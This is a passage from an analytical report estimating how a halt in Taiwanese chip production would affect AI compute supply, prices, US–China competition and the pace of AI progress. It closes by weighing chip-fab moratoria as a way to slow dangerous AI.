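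Accelerators also take time to bring into use after delivery. CoreWeave put this delay at about three months in May 2025, but at only weeks by the end of that year. The table assumes three months and shows how much compute would remain one year after a total stop began, as a share of trend.

| What stops | Compute sold | Compute running |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, immediately | 40% | 50% |
| Packaging, 8 weeks before shipment | 46% | 58% |
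| Wafers, 16 weeks before shipment | 53% | 67% |

If Taiwan were cut off, packaging and wafer production would stop together, so the middle row applies. Even that row is optimistic if finished accelerators can't leave the island. The delays only postpone the loss, and running compute would still fall to 23% of trend after two years.

The delay could confuse buyers if the stop is short. For example, if a fab stopped for three months and its chips normally shipped 16 weeks later, deliveries would start to fall about three weeks after it restarted.

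### Inventories

Stocks of finished chips would offset some of the loss, but only once. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods. Roughly $2.5 billion of the finished goods were H200s that Nvidia probably intended for China, which leaves about $6.3 billion, mostly Blackwell chips. Nvidia was using $13.4 billion of components a quarter, so these chips were equal to about six weeks of production.

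If every designer held that much and sold it all during a cut-off, the stock would rise by about a tenth, and after a year it would be at 44% of trend instead of 40%. The true effect is probably smaller, since Google and Amazon tend to install their own chips quickly. Nvidia's unfinished chips were worth another $8.8 billion, but they are already counted in the production delays, so adding them here would exaggerate the buffer. Nvidia's raw materials, probably in large part HBM, would be useless without processors.

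### Failures and retirement

The model leaves out chip retirements, so its results are slightly too high. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but that is partly because owners replace old chips with better ones, which they could not do in a cut-off. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Its owner would therefore keep it running for as long as it worked.

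Only physical failures would then reduce the stock. No good public figures exist for how often accelerators fail permanently. If 5% failed each year, a total stop would leave 38% of trend after one year instead of 40%, and about 5.5% instead of 6.4% after three.

Chip lifetimes matter more the longer a production stop lasts. If every accelerator lasted exactly six years, 94% of the original stock would still be working after three years, because the stock has grown so fast that few chips are old. If each lasted exactly three years, none would be left.

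### What would survive outside Taiwan

An accelerator needs a processor, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits how many companies can make. For each part, the largest possible *r* is

*r* = *s* / *a*

where *s* is the share of world supply that survives and *a* is the share that AI used before. This assumes that AI gets everything that is left and that accelerators keep needing the same parts in the same proportions.

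The formula at first gives a surprisingly good result for wafers. Epoch AI models TSMC's share of capacity at 5 nanometres and below as 85 to 95%, which leaves 5 to 15% for other companies. TSMC's first Arizona fab would add about 5 percentage points to that if it processed the 20,000 wafers a month TSMC originally planned. AI used only about 10% of wafers at 5 nanometres and below in 2025, but perhaps 35% in 2026.

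| Share of wafers that survives (*s*) | *r*, if AI used 10% before | *r*, if AI used 35% before |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.43 |

In 2025, AI companies could in principle have replaced all the wafers they lost in a disruption by taking over the capacity used to make phone and computer chips outside Taiwan. By the end of 2026, this would replace less than half, because TSMC will have given more of its capacity to AI, leaving less to take from other customers.

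Most of these wafers would also be unavailable at first, because Samsung and Intel would need at least eighteen months to start making a complex accelerator designed for TSMC.

Arizona's first fab is the exception, because it already makes Blackwell processors. If it made only these and each wafer yielded 15 working pairs of large chips, it could supply processors for 300,000 accelerators a month. If each accelerator counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 9 million H100-equivalents a year, or 18% of the roughly 50 million a year that the model implies for the end of 2026.

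But Apple and AMD would have to give up their wafers. If Apple uses 15,000 a month, the rest could supply only 4 or 5% of the original flow. That split is uncertain. tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) notes that the two companies' announced chip numbers don't show how much capacity each uses, because a wafer holds many more small chips than large ones.

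The second Arizona fab should add more wafers once it starts production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC planned to start moving machines into the third fab that September, according to Chen. A cut-off that began at the end of 2026 could delay both fabs, since TSMC would struggle to send engineers from Taiwan.

Packaging would probably be the tightest limit. TSMC has about 90% of advanced packaging, as Akimitsu notes, and some of its competitors' plants are in Taiwan too. If 5 to 10% of world capacity survived, *r* would be between about 0.06 and 0.11, because AI already used 87% of CoWoS in 2025, leaving few other users to displace. TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona won't help at first, and in December it still hadn't announced their capacity, according to Mynavi News' *TSMCが米アリゾナ第5工場に着工、A14までの先端プロセスと先端パッケージングを米国内に集積* (2026).

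Companies could avoid CoWoS by making simpler accelerators such as Nvidia's L40, which uses ordinary graphics memory. But the L40 has well under half the 8-bit speed of an H100, and it runs large models poorly because its memory is slower.

HBM would matter less at first, because SK Hynix and Samsung could supply far more of it than the few remaining processors needed, as long as ships and aircraft could still reach South Korea. It would become a limit later, because AI already takes about 90% of the supply, leaving little to divert from other uses, and some of the newest stacks need base dies from TSMC.

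An *r* of 0.1 is therefore near the top of the plausible range for the first year. The value could rise later as companies built packaging plants and moved designs. If it were 0.05 in the first year, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third, the stock would be at 42%, 18% and 9% of trend. Even a fairly successful recovery would add little to the total stock for several years.

### China's share

Some of the compute still being produced during a disruption would come from Chinese chips, which would be of no use to American companies. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. China's own production is therefore very unlikely to have exceeded 10% of the total, and was probably much less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's accelerators made up about 3% of the computing power sold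 in the third quarter of 2024.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if China invaded Taiwan, AI development in Western countries would suffer far more than in China. The model supports this for new chips, but the United States would still have more total compute for years because of its existing stock. If Chinese companies kept adding 3% of the original world flow and American companies added nothing, the American lead in total compute would shrink from about 7:1 to about 4:1 after three years. The lead would shrink faster if China expanded production, but China's chipmakers might also lose foreign parts and machines in a war.

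### The price of compute

If the supply of compute stops growing but demand doesn't, the price rises until some users buy less. If the elasticity of demand is a constant *ε* and supply is a share *q* of its trend level, the price is *q*^(−1/*ε*) times what it would otherwise have been. No good estimate of *ε* exists for AI compute, so the table uses three assumed values. The one- and two-year columns use *r* = 0.1 and leave out production delays and inventories.

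| Elasticity | End of a three-month stop | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 5.2 times | 28 times |
| 1 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

These are multiples of the price without a disruption, which might itself have been falling. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year and rents followed, computing power that rents for $3 an hour today would rent for about $2 an hour in a year. After one year of the cut-off, it would cost about $10.60 an hour with an elasticity of 0.5, $4.60 with an elasticity of 1, and $3.05 with an elasticity of 2. In the last case, renters would pay almost the same as today and lose only the expected price cut. But rents rose in 2026, so $2 may be too low a baseline.

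The 28-fold increase is very unlikely. An elasticity of 0.5 is realistic for a few weeks, when companies have customers to serve and no time to change their software. Over two years, a higher elasticity is more realistic because they could switch to smaller models, make their programs more efficient or drop the least valuable uses. If elasticity rose from 0.5 at first to 1 after a year and 2 after two years, the price would be 1.6 times its normal level after three months and 2.3 times after both one and two years.

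Demand might also fall, because a war over Taiwan would probably cause a deep recession and investors might stop funding AI companies that lose money. Suppose customers wanted 30% less compute at any given price. With an elasticity of 1, the price would then rise 1.6-fold after one year instead of 2.3-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise 2.6-fold instead of 5.2-fold.

Owners of existing accelerators would gain from higher prices. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their income from customers with long contracts would rise only as those contracts ended. But an accelerator's resale value depends on all the rent it can still earn, so it could jump on the first day of a cut-off, weeks before deliveries began to fall.

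## What less new compute would do to AI development

AI companies use computing power to serve users (inference), to train new models, and to run experiments to work out how to build the next ones. If the supply of new chips were cut off, companies would have roughly the chips they already had, so using more computing power for one purpose would leave less for the others.

### What companies would cut first

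No large AI company publishes a full breakdown of how it uses its computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% for inference in 2025 and 56% for training and experiments. Bernstein said in September 2026 that inference accounted for more demand than training, so the inference share has probably risen since 2025.

Final training runs use a small share of research compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed, a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ calculations in about two days. Experiments and unreleased models probably account for most of the rest.

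If a company's fleet stopped growing, serving its users could quickly crowd out its research. At the 2025 shares, doubling inference would leave 12% of the fleet for everything else, almost four-fifths less than before. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens was already growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Companies would probably postpone their largest training runs first, because they could do so without losing any current customers. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ calculations would have tied up around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". GPT-5 used less computing power than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

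After the United States tightened its chip controls in late 2026, Tencent's president said the company would slow the training of its Hunyuan models and delay updates, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

The next obvious cut would be to compute for free users, who bring in little money and can be given a smaller model. Companies would find it harder to cut experiments without falling behind competitors. Some inference also serves research. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

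### Forecasts of the delay

The most direct forecast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), uses a measure from the evaluation organisation METR called the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

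Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training, *C*, multiplied by the quality of the methods, *A*. Methods improve through experiments, which use computing power *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

A larger *β* means that new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate. From the steady growth of both the time horizon and computing power, the paper derives that their growth rates are proportional. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

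To check this, the paper compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods barely differ from model to model. The time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less so after the paper corrected for how efficiently the companies had trained them.

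The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years, because more of the progress would have to come after the slowdown.

These dates already look too late. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. This acceleration also fits the theory poorly, because sales of AI computing power have grown at a steady 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading labs' research budgets may have grown faster than the market, but better methods are at least as likely an explanation.

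A cut-off would be much more severe than the slowdown in the paper. Its main result describes the long run and would imply no progress at all once computing power stopped growing. The equation for methods is less pessimistic about the first few years. If *E* stays constant and methods were improving at a rate *a*, then after *t* years they are better by a factor of

(1 + *βat*)^(1/*β*)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, which makes *a* about 1.25. The table compares progress during a total stop with normal progress, when computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year.

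| *β* | Progress in 1 year of a total stop | Progress in 3 years of a total stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 normal months | 12 normal months |
| 1 | 4–5 normal months | 9 normal months |
| 2 | 3–4 normal months | 6 normal months |

So AI would keep improving, but a three-year stop would delay progress by at least two years. These results assume that each lab keeps the chips it has, and the richest labs could do better. OpenAI had about 8.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it could buy out other users, its computing power could keep growing at the usual 2.5-fold a year for more than two and a half years before it had every chip. But its competitors would try the same thing. If the leading labs together started with a third of the world's stock, they could all grow at that pace for about 14 months.

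Some older forecasts treated war as one of the main obstacles to advanced AI. In the 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. One condition, which they gave a 70% chance, was that war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would not derail progress.

A 30% risk of war over twenty years is about 1.8% a year, which people might still call low. At that rate, the chance of a war in the next three years is only about 5%, so the risk matters much less if the important advances are close. The world's stock of AI chips was also less than a tenth of its present size when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, so a war now would leave labs with far more chips to work with. Their method also counts a war as a failure, though in many cases it would only cause a delay.

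### Progress from better methods

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Sales of AI chips didn't speed up nearly as much, so at first sight the faster fall in loss is strong evidence for better methods.

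But OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. Similarly, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved its problems, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large supply of unused computing capacity at once. If that is right, part of the jump is a one-time catch-up that depended on having the chips.

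There is better evidence for methods in models with the same pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports the comparison he made, using a version of Epoch AI's index of general capability:

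| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o, although the two predict text almost equally well. Most of the gain came from training models to reason step by step, but this method also needs chips. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that the general speed-up in capabilities came just as companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

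Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference is evidence of better chips rather than better methods. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index Li used in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* leaves out software maturity and the efficiency of particular models. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of agent capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of peak computing power.

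A cut-off would therefore end this gain too. By the index, Nvidia's next step from the GB300 to the VR200 would more than double the capacity of each GPU, but it depends on manufacturing new chips.

### Do better methods need more chips?

One argument that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on large amounts of compute comes from small experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware. In less than two years they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Each run used a single eight-GPU machine's worth of computing power.

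OpenAI says AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and thinks AI could find many of them as soon as 2027. A METR investigation of Anthropic found that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

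However, a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. METR (2026) warns that this applies to the speedrun, whose model has 124 million parameters, while frontier models may have well over 100 billion. METR also notes that the speedrun records include only the ideas that worked. A lab has to test promising ideas at increasing scale, and the last tests are expensive. OpenAI concedes that its field relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

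The finding about Anthropic is also weak evidence about the effects of a cut-off. Anthropic published METR's report with the analysis of bottlenecks redacted, and the acceleration took place while the industry's supply of chips was growing quickly, so compute may not yet have been a bottleneck.

A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives a rough idea of how much each input matters. Asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, according to OpenAI. If losing 30% of the compute hurts as much as losing 40% of the people, compute matters somewhat more. An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues combines the two inputs as

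*E*^(1−*α*) × *L*^*α*

where *L* is labour. The survey answers imply an *α* of about 0.4. If AI agents doubled a team's labour while its computing power stayed fixed, its total research input would rise by about a third.

The 0.4 comes from hypothetical questions about three months, so it could be well off. But a value between 0 and 1 is more plausible than either extreme, and it means the table's estimates of lost progress are somewhat too pessimistic. The correction is limited because AI agents also run on chips, so during a cut-off every extra agent would take computing power from the experiments it was meant to design.

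### Would the West lose more than China?

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI development more than China's. This holds for new chips because American AI chips come largely from Taiwan, while Chinese ones now come from China, as the former US official Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

The United States has far more of the existing stock of computing power than China. Epoch AI puts the American share at 72% and China's at about 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of about 16 to 1. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts the American stock at more than 30 million H100-equivalents and China's at around one million, but the Chinese figure includes only Chinese-designed chips.

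China also depends on Taiwan's fabs more than its separate supply chain suggests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to foreign data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The operators of those data centres could cut off Chinese customers on the first day of a war. If Epoch AI's 10% covers only chips inside China, losing that access would raise the American advantage in usable compute from about 5:1 to 7:1 before the advantage began to shrink.

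America's lead over China in computing power would shrink slowly. If China added 3% of the world's original deliveries each year, as assumed earlier, its computing power would grow by about 27% in the first year of a cut-off, while the American stock would hardly grow. Growth of 27% is still very slow for an industry used to 150%.

Even that assumes China's fabs keep working normally. McGuire thinks Huawei is probably stuck at 7 nanometres. Its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two processors to come close to the specifications of a single H100, and probably performed quite a bit worse in practice. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the output is usable.

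China's reliance on foreign machines is its bigger weakness. It imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type, according to ChinaTalk. SMIC prints its most advanced chips with these machines, which use 193-nanometre light. A war would probably stop deliveries and servicing. SMIC could keep using the machines it has, but would find it hard to expand. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises Epoch AI research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

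China could retaliate against the fabs that remained in the West by restricting supplies. More than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). As with neon and helium, the effect would depend on stocks and on how quickly other suppliers could fill the gap.

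The claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore right about growth but misleading about who would be ahead. A peaceful Chinese takeover of Taiwan, or a blockade that didn't disrupt Chinese trade, would be worse for the United States because SMIC could keep its foreign suppliers.

The gap between American and Chinese models could still narrow. Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, and they use far less computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could widen to nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Copying is easier than discovery, so Chinese labs could catch up more easily if American progress slowed to a third of its usual pace. How much more easily depends on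 whether American labs still let Chinese labs use their models.

### Established companies and newcomers

The effects of having less new compute could differ as much between companies as between countries. Google, one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, could move chips from less profitable work to its AI lab. A lab that rents chips could rely on its contracts until they ended, but the owner could then charge several times as much or keep the chips for its own use.

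A new AI company would have no chips of its own and no rental contracts signed before a cut-off. The rent for chips might more than double within a year of the cut-off, in which case investors would have to put up more than twice as much money for the same experiments, probably during a recession. New companies would do best in areas where a clever method matters more than scale.

The new American controls on China show on a small scale how a shortage of new compute affects AI companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times. The outlook is much worse for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They make no profit and need to keep releasing new models to raise money, so a delay in training also threatens their funding.

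### Limiting AI by limiting fabs

Some people want to slow AI on purpose, and the concentration of chipmaking gives them a possible way to do it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list measures that governments could use if they agreed to halt dangerous AI work. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their list includes these measures for chipmaking:

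| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | high |
| Shut down fabs in a way others can verify | high |
| Control equipment and materials, such as EUV machines | medium |
| Inspect fabs, for example to limit output or allow only approved designs | medium |
| Check that new chips contain built-in controls on their use | low |

One plan that Barnett and colleagues describe is a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. They consider it feasible because advanced fabs are few, large, expensive and fragile. Rival states could confirm a closure from satellite images and electricity use, without seeing any company's software. In late 2026 this would be easier still at the newest nodes, because TSMC makes all its N3 and N2 wafers at a few sites in Taiwan.

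OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not to cross each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, according to IT之家. A limit on chip fabrication would avoid this problem by slowing both kinds of training, since both need chips.

Closing whole fabs to stop AI chip production would also stop production of phone and computer processors, which are made on the same lines. The fabs could instead keep running under a ban on accelerator designs, but that would require inspectors inside them and Taiwan's consent. China would have to accept the same rules at SMIC, or it would become the main producer of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues say a state could impose a moratorium alone as a last resort. Its rivals might well regard that as an attack.

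The most serious problem with a moratorium on chip production is that it doesn't affect the chips already in data centres. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on how soon governments adopt it, but they think it could delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or on research into better methods.

The earlier equation shows how much depends on timing. With *β* = 1 and no growth in anyone's computing power, this is how long labs would need to reach a dangerous level of capability:

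| Distance from dangerous AI at the normal pace | Time needed under a moratorium |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 6 years |
| 2 years | 60 years |

The last figure is far beyond what the equation can reliably predict, but it shows that a delay of decades is possible if the moratorium starts early enough. However, if the leading labs could triple their computing power by buying out other users, they could continue at the normal pace for about 14 months. A moratorium that began when dangerous AI was a year away might then not delay it at all. For a late start, Barnett and colleagues propose that governments instead monitor the existing chips or switch them off. Governments would have to find and supervise tens of millions of chips, which is much harder than watching a few dozen fabs.
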